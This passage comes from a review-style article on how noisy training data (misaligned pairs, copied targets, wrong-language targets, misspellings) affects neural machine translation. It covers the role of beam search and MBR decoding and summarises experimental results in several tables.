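Meng, Wu and Monz (2024) came closest to replicating the 2018 study in *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*. They trained Transformers on 5.8 million German–English pairs with 10, 30 or 50% of them replaced by raw ParaCrawl data, and on the remaining clean pairs alone. The 50% mixture has equal amounts of clean and raw data, so comparing it with the clean half alone shows the effect of adding 100% noise. In that comparison, the raw crawl lowered the score by 2.4 points, a quarter of the loss in the 2018 study.

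Meng and colleagues also made misaligned pairs that look more like real ones, because filters remove shuffled sentences too easily. They searched a large pool of target sentences for ones of similar length that shared words with the correct translation, and chose the candidate that an automatic scorer (LASER or COMET) rated closest in meaning to the source. Human raters scored the overlap in meaning from 1 to 5, giving real misaligned pairs 3.1, the imitations 2.6 to 2.7, and shuffled pairs 1.2.

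The table shows how many points each type of noise lowered BLEU, compared with training on the clean remainder. It covers German–English and English–Sinhala, a smaller task with 0.9 million pairs.

| Noise | Language pair | 11% added | 43% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | German–English | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Misaligned, chosen with LASER | German–English | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
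| Misaligned, chosen with COMET | German–English | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Raw crawl | English–Sinhala | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Misaligned, chosen with LASER | English–Sinhala | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Misaligned, chosen with COMET | English–Sinhala | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 |

For German–English, misalignment lowers the score by about as much as Khayrallah and Koehn found with shuffled sentences (1.9 points). The raw crawl, however, is now only slightly more harmful than misalignment, and in the Sinhala experiment it is the least harmful of the three. Misalignment lowers the Sinhala system's score by 6.6 points, nearly a third of its score with clean training data, so the 2018 figures would not reliably predict how much misalignment harms translation for a small language. The smaller corpus may be part of the reason, since it gives the model fewer good pairs to learn from.

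Meng and colleagues don't say which release of ParaCrawl they used, so cleaner data could again explain part of the drop from 9.9 to 2.4. They also didn't test copied targets separately. In the English–French experiment by Li and colleagues, copies were again far worse than misordered targets, which lowered the score by about 1.0 point at 50% added, but the copies did only a third as much damage as in 2018. So copied targets still rank as the most harmful noise, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the system.

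Experiments on language models have kept the same approach. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces target sentences with unrelated ones, for example pairing "Swimming at night is dangerous" with a French sentence about the strawberry season.

### Small errors in meaning

The faults in the 2018 experiment are extreme, with every word out of place or the whole sentence untranslated. Briakou and Carpuat (2021), in *Beyond Noise*, applied the same method to pairs that are almost right. They started with about 750,000 French–English pairs from WikiMatrix that a classifier had judged equivalent in meaning, and corrupted a growing share of them in one of three ways. They replaced words with more general or more specific ones (such as "document" for "report"), replaced phrases with others of the same grammatical type, or deleted a phrase from one side. They trained three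 Transformers per setting with different random seeds, which makes their results more reliable than those from single runs.

| Corrupted pairs | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases replaced | 30.9 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Phrases deleted | 30.9 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.5 |
| Words made more general or specific | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 25.2 |

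Corrupting up to 20% of the sentence pairs made almost no difference. Even with every pair corrupted, the models kept more than 80% of the score they reached with clean data, whereas the 2018 system lost over a third of its score with 5% copied targets. The type of error also mattered. With half the pairs corrupted, changing single words lowered the score by 5.9 points and replacing whole phrases lowered it by 0.5, although replacing a phrase looks like the bigger error.

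One possible reason is that the noise is consistent. Bansal and colleagues distinguish random noise, which a model can in principle average out with enough data, from noise that depends on the sentence, as when "cat" always becomes "dog". Replacing a word with a more general one is closer to the second kind, because the same word tends to get the same few substitutes. Consistency doesn't explain why the score was higher at 70% than at 50%, and Briakou and Carpuat give no reason. The gap was much larger than the variation between the three runs of each setting (a standard deviation under 0.4).

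They also scored the output with METEOR, a metric that accepts synonyms. When word substitution corrupted every pair, BLEU fell by 18% and METEOR by 9%. Some of the BLEU loss therefore comes from differences in wording, and the same may be true of the smaller losses in the 2018 experiment, which used only BLEU.

### Which types a filter can catch

How much a type of noise matters in practice also depends on whether software can remove it before training. Herold and colleagues mixed each type with an equal number of clean sentence pairs and measured how often a filter classified pairs correctly, so guessing would score 50%. They tested LASER, which compares the meanings of the two sentences in a pair, and a filter based on probabilities from translation and language models, each with and without a language identifier.

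For German–English, the language identifier alone detected copied targets and French text with 96–97% accuracy, and the probability filter detected misordered targets with 95% accuracy. The best result for shuffled misaligned pairs was 72%, from LASER, and the best for pairs missing half of the target was 69%. Khmer–English was harder. The identifier's accuracy on copied targets fell to 86%, and the probability filter without the identifier did better on them, at 93%.

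On copied targets, LASER scored 14% for German–English and 2% for Khmer–English, far below guessing, because two identical sentences have identical meanings and so look like a perfect match. Filtering a crawl by LASER score alone would therefore keep the copies and throw out real translations.

The language identifier had a different problem, rejecting at least a third of the pairs of up to five words, even though Khayrallah and Koehn had found such pairs mostly harmless or slightly useful.

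Misalignment remains hard for filters to detect, and it is the most common fault in the crawled data that people have audited. The 72% is optimistic because it comes from shuffled sentences. When Meng and colleagues tested four filters, including LASER and COMET, on more realistic misaligned pairs, all four did about as well as guessing.

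## Why copied targets do the most damage, and what noise does to the output

Copied targets did far more damage to Khayrallah and Koehn's neural system than any other single type of noise. Much of the difference comes from beam search, which looks for the most probable output. Copied targets put all of the noise's probability on one output for each source sentence, so beam search is more likely to choose it.

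### A worked example

In this idealised example, an experimenter adds copied targets equal to 10% of the clean data, which makes the noise share 9.1%, and the model learns the mixture exactly. For every source, it gives 90.9% of its probability to translations and 9.1% to copying. For a 20-token sentence, the best translation has a probability of 0.8 per token, since other wordings are possible at each step. The first token of a copy is improbable, but each later token has a probability of 0.99 because the source determines what comes next.

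- Best translation: 0.909 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.010
- Copy of the source: 0.091 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.075

The copy is seven times as probable as the best translation. If the model sampled its outputs at random, it would produce this copy only about once in thirteen tries, because translations together have most of the probability. But that probability is split over so many wordings that no single one gets much of it.

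If the noise consists of misordered targets instead, its probability is spread over many different outputs. Twenty different words have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders, so any particular order has a probability of at most 0.091 / 20! ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Noise this scattered cannot become the most probable output at any level found in a realistic corpus.

The next table gives the probability of the partial outputs as the sentence grows.

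| Tokens produced | Best translation | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.075 |

Greedy search takes the most probable first token, which belongs to the translation, so it never produces the copy. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, so it can retain the copy while the copy is still less probable than the translation. From the eleventh token on, the copy is more probable, and the gap keeps widening.

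Long sentences are therefore more at risk than short ones. With 1% copies added, the copy scores higher than the best translation from 22 tokens upwards. The result also depends on the probability the model gives each token of its translation. At 0.9 per token instead of 0.8, the best translation scores 0.11, which is higher than the copy.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) generalises this argument. Suppose a source has N equally likely good outputs and M equally likely bad ones, which make up the noise. A bad output becomes the most probable one when the noise share exceeds 1/(1 + N/M). With 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, the threshold is a third. For copies, M is 1, so a noise share of 1% is enough once a sentence has 100 equally likely translations. For a scientific abstract with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, the threshold for ten bad outputs is only about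 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

The threshold does not depend on model quality. A perfectly trained model reproduces the training distribution, including its most probable output, so better training alone does not remove the problem.

Random sampling, which draws each token according to its probability, has the opposite weakness. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A random sample contains ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice at every word.

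Copied targets are very hard to detect from the training loss. In the worked example, the noise multiplies the probability of a clean reference by 0.909 once for the whole sentence, which adds 0.095 to the sentence's loss, or about 0.005 per token. Random wrong tokens, like those in Peng and Jin's experiment, can add 0.095 at every token. A model that copies most of its input can therefore have nearly the same NLL on clean text as one that translates well.

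### What trained models do

Ott and colleagues measured the probabilities that the example assumes. Their English–French model gave the first token of a copy a very low probability, which matched the rate of copies in the training data. After about three tokens, each further token was almost certain. Each good translation had a low probability. On 500 test sentences, the five outputs of beam search together had 4.7% of the model's probability on average, or about 1% per output, the same as in the example. On the validation set they had 14.6%, so a copy would be less likely to outscore them there.

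They then replaced a share of the targets in their small copy-free corpus with copies. Without copies, BLEU improved as the beam got wider. With 1% copies, BLEU at a beam width of 20 was 3.3 points lower than without noise. With 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every beam width except greedy search. Researchers already knew that wide beams lower BLEU, and copies in the training data turned out to be at least part of the reason.

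The model had learned the copying rate quite accurately. When Ott and colleagues sampled outputs at random, the share of full and partial copies matched the share of copies in the training data. Beam search turned copying from a minority behaviour into the usual output.

Real training data gave a much smaller effect. On the WMT'14 English–French task, where at most 2% of training pairs are copies, the share of copies in the output rose from 2.6% with greedy search to 3.5% with a beam of 20. The copies found with greedy search probably have two causes. The overlap rule wrongly counts some translations of sentences full of names as copies. Also, when a sentence begins with a name, the translation and the copy share their first token, so that token doesn't steer greedy search away from the copy.

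The artificial copies probably also did more harm than real ones because they were made from the same kind of sentences as the test set. Many real copies are menus and notices, and a model may learn from them to copy only that kind of text. None of these experiments tests this directly.

Ott and colleagues found the problem by accident when they plotted the probability of sampled translations against their BLEU scores. For one source sentence, about the first nine episodes of a television series, a cluster of outputs that copied the English had very high probability but BLEU scores near zero. They tried filtering the training data with a model trained on clean text, and discarding finished outputs that overlapped with the source by half or more. Each method greatly reduced the drop in BLEU at wide beams, and together they gained 0.5 BLEU over the original system.

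Khayrallah and Koehn measured copying in much noisier conditions. With 20% copied targets added, 60% of their system's outputs were identical to the source, although copies made up a sixth of the training data. With 10% added, 57% of the outputs needed fewer edits to match the source than to match the reference. The phrase-based statistical system produced at most one exact copy.

The worked example would predict even more copying. With 20% copied data added, the copy scores higher than the translation for any sentence of eight tokens or more, which is nearly every sentence in a news article. Real models are less uniform than the example, and beam search sometimes drops the copy before its score catches up.

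During training, the translation scores of these noisy systems first rose and then collapsed. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to overfitting on the copied part of the corpus, but the calculation suggests that the collapse could happen without overfitting. After the model learns that a copy always continues once started, beam search will find the copy, even if the model gives copying no more than its true share of the probability.

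Copying is also easy to learn. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracks a multilingual language model during pretraining. The model could repeat a word with 94.1% accuracy after 9.5 billion tokens, but it first correctly translated words that look different in the two languages at around 11 billion. The share of copies among its answers on a word-translation task peaked at 56.3% between these points and then fell for the rest of training. This copying is a stage of learning that doesn't require faulty pairs, so copies in a model's output are not in themselves evidence of training noise.

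### Choosing the output by agreement

If beam search is part of the cause, a different way of choosing the output should reduce the copying. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws a pool of translations from the model at random and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. For a pool of n samples s₁ to sₙ and a similarity measure u, it chooses the sample sᵢ with the highest value of

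(1/n) Σⱼ u(sᵢ, sⱼ), with j running from 1 to n.

At the noise level of the worked example, a pool of 100 samples contains about nine copies. The copies are identical to each other but have almost nothing in common with the 91 translations, so each copy's average similarity to the pool is about 0.09. If two translations of the same sentence typically have a similarity of 0.4, each translation averages about 0.36, well above the copies. At that similarity, a copy would score higher than a translation only if copies made up more than about 29% of the pool.

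Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, compared beam search with MBR decoding on Transformers whose training data contained between 0.1% and 50% copies. Beam search used a beam of five, and MBR decoding used 100 samples, with overlap in character sequences as the similarity measure. With about 10% copies in the training data, about half of beam search's outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% for MBR decoding. For Arabic to German, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up between 5% and 25% of the data.

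The same trained model can therefore copy half of its input or very little of it, depending on the decoding method. Müller and Sennrich conclude that beam search is at least partly responsible for a weakness that others had attributed to the model or its training. They also call the setting artificial, since copies are easy to remove from a corpus.

MBR decoding has drawbacks when the training data is fairly clean. It did not beat beam search when there were few copies, and scoring 100 samples against each other takes nearly 10,000 comparisons per sentence. Its output also reflects the biases of the similarity measure, so its translations are too short when that measure is sentence-level BLEU.

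### Empty outputs

Like a copy, an empty output can be more probable than any translation. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable outputs of several models, which beam search usually misses. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of source sentences with a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of prompts with the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. For two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rates were 16% and 7.7%.

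Empty outputs follow a pattern similar to that of copies. The translation model gave the empty output less probability as sentences got longer, but the number of possible translations grew much faster, so the empty output was more often the most probable one for long sentences. When the search had to return an output of a fixed length, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant.

It is less certain whether faulty training pairs cause the empty outputs. A model fine-tuned on short stories gave the empty string a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000, although the stories were much cleaner than translation data. Yoshida and colleagues regard this as a model error. They prove that noise alone can produce a bad top output, but they don't show how many of the observed cases come from noise.

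### Output in the wrong language

A multilingual translation model can translate between languages that were not paired in its training data, which researchers call zero-shot translation. For example, a model trained on French–English and English–German can translate French into German. Zero-shot translation often produces output in the wrong language.

Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, followed beam search step by step and found the same mechanism as for copies. In one French-to-German example, the first English token had a log-probability of −3.58, or a probability of about 3%, but the later English tokens all had high probabilities. With a beam of five, the English version dropped out after a few steps, but with a beam of 20 it stayed in the beam, ranked first from the seventh step, and became the output.

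Averaged over twelve language directions, 22.9% of outputs were in the wrong language at a beam size of five and 31.3% at a beam size of 20. With the larger beam, the share of outputs wrongly translated into English rose from 15.0% to 20.3%, and the share in the source language rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. Most of the source-language outputs were near-copies of the source. For French to German, they had an average BLEU of 85.3 against it. When Yang and colleagues added a language identifier's score to the beam search, the wrong-language rate at a beam size of five fell from 22.9% to 7.7%.

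Their experiments leave the training data unchanged, so they cannot show where the wrong-language probability comes from. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) ran a language identifier over OPUS-6, a multilingual corpus that pairs English with five other languages, and found that 5.8% of the targets were in the wrong language, mainly the source language. They removed those pairs and trained again. The table shows the share of zero-shot outputs in the wrong language before and after.

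| Training data | How the model receives the language labels | All pairs | Wrong-language pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-6 | Source and target | 20.6% | 7.0% |
| OPUS-6 | Target only | 32.1% | 10.0% |
| WMT-6 (1.5% wrong-language targets) | Source and target | 37.8% | 23.9% |
| WMT-6 | Target only | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| OPUS-100 (100 languages) | Not specified | 92.7% | 45.0% |

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary, accidental noise makes a model write in the wrong language. It also shows that a standard test can easily miss the problem. Removing the noise barely changed BLEU on the language pairs the models had trained on, where only 1.7% to 1.9% of outputs were in the wrong language before the removal. When a model has seen plenty of good examples of a translation direction, they apparently outweigh the bad ones.

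Noise explains only part of the failure. About 1.3% of the English–Chinese targets and 1.1% of the English–Japanese ones were in the wrong language. But in zero-shot translation, where the model hasn't seen the language pair in training, the OPUS-6 model with target labels chose the wrong language 32.6% of the time for Chinese and 2.1% for Japanese. Romanian had the noisiest pairs (9.2%) but a fairly low rate of wrong-language output (14.3%). The model also shares one vocabulary among all its languages. In zero-shot French to German, it gave around 39% of its probability to tokens from languages other than German. Blocking those tokens during decoding worked about as well as cleaning the data, and doing both brought the first row of the table down to 3.1%.

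Large language models have a related fault, producing tokens in the wrong language, which greedy search does not avoid. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examines the steps where a token from another language is among the candidates that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, might sample. At those steps, the foreign token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, whereas the first token of a copied target is improbable. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so blocking the wrong languages works here too.

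A model can also answer in the wrong language because it lacks training, even when the training data contains no faulty examples. *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025) reports that a base model did this for 65% of the inputs in language pairs that the fine-tuning data did not cover. Fine-tuning on other language pairs cut this to 31%.

### Fluent nonsense and loops

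Misaligned pairs may do harm that BLEU does not measure. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) studied hallucinations, which are outputs with little or no relation to the source. They distinguished fluent sentences on another subject from outputs that get stuck repeating a phrase.

One study added 21,000 misaligned sentence pairs from a different corpus, the WMT data, to 160,000 German–English pairs of transcribed talks, so that about 12% of the training data was noise. Its four experiments differed only in how often the same sentences recurred in the noise. The researchers tested each model on ordinary talks and on a probe set of 21 sentences from the same source as the noise, and checked the probe outputs by hand.

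| Added noise | BLEU on ordinary test set | Outputs for the 21 probe sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 targets, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them word-for-word training targets |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different targets | 34.03 | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
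| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | The wrong training target every time |

BLEU on the test set changed by no more than 0.4 points, and three of the noisy models scored higher than the clean one, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have seen nothing wrong. But on the probe sentences, up to 16 of 21 outputs (76%) were repetitive nonsense.

The repetition patterns fit the distinction between concentrated and scattered noise. Noise is concentrated when 21 targets recur with thousands of different sources. A model that could recognise the noisy text by its style would assign each of these targets about 1/21, or 5%, of the probability for any such source, which is more than the best translation gets in the worked example. The model did output these targets for probe sources it had never seen. For example, it translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant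 situation as a sentence about a football player's victory.

When one source has 1,000 unrelated targets, no target is more likely than the rest, so the model can learn little more than which English words are common. Search then strings together common phrases. The output for the same German sentence was a chain of fragments like "has been in the past". Raunak and colleagues suggest that this pattern of noise makes the decoder unstable, but they leave a proper study of the training dynamics to others.

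With only 21 sentences, the true rate behind 16 out of 21 could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. In the opposite direction, English to German, the model with recurring sources looped on 10 of the 21 sentences, and the one with recurring targets hallucinated on only 2. The probe sentences were also far from a random sample. In two of the four experiments, the model had trained on each of those exact sources 1,000 times with wrong targets, so it was almost certain to fail on them.

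The steady BLEU score is also partly due to the experiment's design. The noise came from WMT text and the test set from talks, so the model could learn to make errors on one kind of text and stay accurate on the other. Khayrallah and Koehn gave the same explanation for why their system produced so little French.

Models can also hallucinate without noise in the training data. In another experiment, Raunak and colleagues looked for training pairs that the model could reproduce only if it had trained on them, a sign that it had memorised them. They then inserted a common word at the start of each source sentence. This produced an entirely different translation for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences. Some of the memorised pairs were odd but correct, such as a line of eating noises.

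Repetitive training text can also cause loops more directly. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) finds a strong correlation between the amount of repetition in a language model's training text and in its output. Blocking the model's attention to repeated words during training reduced the loops. In the translation experiment, loops appeared without repetitive targets, since each of the 1,000 targets was an ordinary sentence.

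### When a noisy model writes training data

Developers often train one translation model on the output of another. In knowledge distillation, a large model translates the source side of the training data, and a smaller model learns from these translations instead of the original targets. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary text in the target language into the source language to create new training pairs. If the first model hallucinates, its errors become training noise for the next one.

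Raunak and colleagues used their four noisy models for both purposes and estimated the hallucinations automatically. They flagged an output if its LASER similarity to the source was in the lowest 1% and it either repeated phrases or also appeared as the translation of a different source.

| Model that produced the data | Distillation: flagged pairs out of about 160,000 | Back-translation: flagged pairs out of 1 million |
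|---|---|---|
| Original human translations | 41 | – |
| Trained without added noise | 120 | – |
| Different sources, different targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| 21 recurring targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| 21 recurring sources | 124 | 3 |
| 21 recurring pairs | 136 | 12 |

Raunak and colleagues point out that every noisy model raised the count above the 41 in the original corpus, but the model without added noise raised it too, to three times that number. In distillation, only the model with recurring targets did clearly worse than the clean one. They give no figure for a clean model in back-translation.

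The 1% limit also means that the method can flag at most 10,000 of the million back-translations, so 7,280 may be far too low. The model with recurring targets gave the same translation to different sources in 176,184 cases, before the similarity test removed most of them. The method missed most loops, which is one reason for the low count in the row for recurring sources. The model with recurring sources may also loop only on the 21 sources that it had seen with so many targets.

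The experiment did not include training further models on the generated data, so it does not measure the harm to such models. In distillation, a hallucination ends up on the target side. In back-translation, it ends up on the source side, paired with a real target sentence, so the next model at least does not learn to write the hallucination.

Changing how the first model generates data may help. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trains the smaller model on several translations of each source instead of one. In most language pairs, the resulting models hallucinated less than those from standard distillation. The comparison does not vary the noise in the original data, so it does not show that the method removes errors inherited from that data.

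### How often it happens in practice

Hallucinations are rare in ordinary use. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a language model fine-tuned for translation, to translate half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 39 of the German translations (0.01%) and 2,192 of the Chinese ones (0.46%). Native speakers checked the flagged development-set outputs and confirmed serious errors in 87% of the German and 97% of the Chinese ones. At the German rate, a test set of 3,000 sentences would most likely contain no hallucinations.

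Tang and colleagues found that quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely, but they do not trace the hallucinations to faulty training pairs. Fine-tuning the model to prefer a good translation over its own hallucinated one cut the hallucination rate by 96% on average, so developers can reduce hallucinations without knowing their cause.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, looked for signs of hallucination inside the model. When it hallucinated, the model relied on the source slightly more than usual, but it drew on only a few source tokens and kept using the same ones at nearly every step. A detector built on these signs can catch bad outputs whatever caused them. On training noise as a cause, the paper cites Briakou and Carpuat's finding that models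 trained on pairs with differences in meaning produce repetitive or incoherent text more often.

The effect of faulty data on the output is easiest to see in languages with very few training examples, where a few bad pairs make up a large share of the total. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes a translator for Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon, that sometimes returned nothing or inserted incorrect elements. The developers concluded that it had learned these errors from its training data. They removed 6% of the entries and corrected basic errors in about 10%, and the translations improved.

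*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) gives an even clearer example from Mandan, a Native American language. Some of the Mandan example sentences included a linguist's grammatical labels, and the model put one of these labels, "1sg.poss-pro", into an English translation.

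## Misspellings in training data: harm on clean text, help on messy text

Misspellings usually occur in the source text and, unlike copied targets and misaligned pairs, don't train a model to write the wrong thing. A German reader can still understand "Der Aussschuss hat den Berciht gestern angenommen", and the English target is still the right translation. Users make similar mistakes when they type into a translation system, so misspelled training data may prepare a model for real input. Researchers therefore usually test models trained on such data on both clean and misspelled sentences.

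### How one wrong letter changes the input

Most translation models rely on software that keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into subword units from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelled word is rarely in the vocabulary, so the software splits it too, often into pieces unrelated to the word. Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020), in *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "anderen" (German for "others"), misspelled as "andare". Their software splits the misspelling into "and" and "are", so the model receives two unrelated vectors instead of the one for "anderen".

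In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that a typical small translation model split English words into an average of 1.25 pieces in clean text and 2.71 when every word contained a keyboard typo.

Small typos can change a translation a lot. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis swapped two neighbouring letters in the word for "users" in a Latvian sentence about Twitter users. Depending on which letters they swapped, the translation referred to "Twitter's lieutenants" or "the Twitter countryside".

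### Models that trained only on clean text

The best-known experiment on this is by Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They tested three systems on talks translated into English from German, French and Czech. One system read subwords and the other two had access to single characters. The test sentences contained one of these kinds of error:

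- two neighbouring letters swapped inside each word of four letters or more
- the letters of each word scrambled, either completely or with the first and last letters left in place
- one letter per word replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard
- natural errors, which came from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing, and which replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling (40–51% of the test words)

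The German subword system scored 34.2 BLEU on clean text, 3.4 on text with swapped letters and 0.6 on text with keyboard typos. On natural errors, the three German systems lost 58% to 69% of their clean-text scores. The test text was much noisier than ordinary typing, but a native speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled German passage that the systems failed on.

Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on German with natural errors, and running a spell-checker first raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the spell-checker made the translations slightly worse.

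### Training on the errors

Belinkov and Bisk then corrupted the source side of the whole training set and retrained one of the character-based systems, which builds a vector for each word from its letters. The table shows its BLEU scores for German.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Fully scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
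| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Fully scrambled | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural mixed | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of error removed almost all the harm from that kind but helped little with most of the others. The mixed training set gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

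Training on artificial errors lowered scores on clean text by one or two points, while training on natural errors lowered them by nine. Much of this difference is probably due to how the noise was added. The procedure replaced every word that had a recorded error, so the model never saw the correct spelling of those words, which made up more than a third of the German training text.

The 34.6 on natural errors is also less impressive than it looks, because the training and test errors came from the same list of 1,344 German words with about 2.5 misspellings each. A model can memorise a list of that size, so the score is weak evidence of how well it handles misspellings outside the list.

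No combination of artificial errors in the training data helped models much with natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined roughly 40 of the natural German errors and found that 34% were phonetic spellings ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32% were missing letters, but none of their artificial errors removed a letter.

### Adding missing letters

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a character-level Transformer after altering 40% of the source words. They deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped a letter in each of these words, applying each method to 10% of all words. They drew new errors on each pass through the data, so the same word appeared in many forms, including the correct one. They then tested the model on lists of natural errors it had not trained on, which is a fairer test than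 training and testing on the same list.

The table shows how many BLEU points the artificial errors added, compared with training on clean text. The brackets give the share of test words that were misspelled.

| Source language | Clean test | Few errors | More errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.67 | +0.22 (2.4%) | +3.39 (9.7%) | +10.85 (39.4%) |
| French | +0.33 | +1.15 (3.3%) | +3.59 (13.5%) | +7.95 (53.7%) |
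| Czech | −0.39 | −0.12 (1.6%) | +0.60 (6.1%) | +2.27 (24.5%) |

At the highest error rate, training on misspelled text recovered half of the BLEU that the German model had lost to misspellings, and about a fifth of what the Czech model had lost. Deletions mattered most. Trained on all four kinds of error, the German model scored 23.3 on the worst test set. Without deletions in training it scored 15.0, not far above the 12.5 of the model trained on clean text. This explains much of the disagreement with Belinkov and Bisk, whose artificial errors neither removed nor added letters.

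For German and Czech, the gain on misspelled text exceeds the loss on clean text once roughly 2% of the words are misspelled. Real text is often near that level. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a test set of Reddit posts are misspelled. On that test set, training on artificial errors lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1, which amounts to no effect.

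Karpukhin and colleagues add that many odd spellings on Reddit are deliberate, such as "catho" for "catholique", and that training on random typos doesn't prepare a model for them. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) imitated how people write on social media and recovered part of the lost translation quality.

### The price on clean text

*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (Chaoui and Khoury, 2025) varied the amount of noise in training and testing together. Coptic is the last stage of the Egyptian language, and its old manuscripts have holes, ambiguous letters and unusual spellings. The study fine-tuned existing models on 59 books of the Bible, each with three French translations, and tested them on four others. In a corrupted verse, each Coptic character had a 2% chance of being deleted, a 2% chance of swapping with its neighbour, and a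 10% chance of being replaced by a similar-looking letter. The French side stayed clean.

The table shows the COMET scores of their better model. The columns give the share of corrupted verses in the test set.

| Corrupted verses in training | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.731 | 0.717 | 0.679 | 0.650 | 0.579 |
| 10% | 0.733 | 0.725 | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.665 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.675 |
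| 50% | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.698 | 0.683 |
| 100% | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.688 |

Corrupting every training verse lowered the score on clean text by 0.012 and raised it on fully corrupted text by 0.109. Most of that gain (0.086) came from corrupting the first 10% of verses, without measurably lowering the clean-text score. Chaoui and Khoury recommend corrupting 50% as a general compromise. In their table, though, 50% beats 10% only once the share of damaged verses in the text to translate passes a threshold somewhere between 10% and 30%, so 10% looks like the better choice for a well-preserved collection. Differences of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance. The training and test errors were also generated the same way, so real manuscripts would probably benefit less.

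Misspellings need not lower the score on clean text if the correct spellings stay in the training data. Bergmanis and colleagues kept their corpora of 22 to 45 million sentence pairs and added a second copy with errors on the source side, an added-noise ratio of 100%. Scores on clean text rose by 0.1 to 0.4 BLEU. For Latvian, the average over the test sets rose from 16.0 to 19.0. At the same ratio, copied targets had lowered the score of Khayrallah and Koehn's system by 24 points.

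Passban and colleagues got a similar result with much less noise. They took a subword Transformer already trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs and continued its training on data where half of the sentences contained one misspelled word each. For English to German, the score on clean text rose from 28.5 to 28.8, and the score with 30% of test words misspelled rose from 11.9 to 21.8. Some of the small gain on clean text may come from the extra training. The errors in training and testing again came from the same lists.

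### Reading characters instead of subwords

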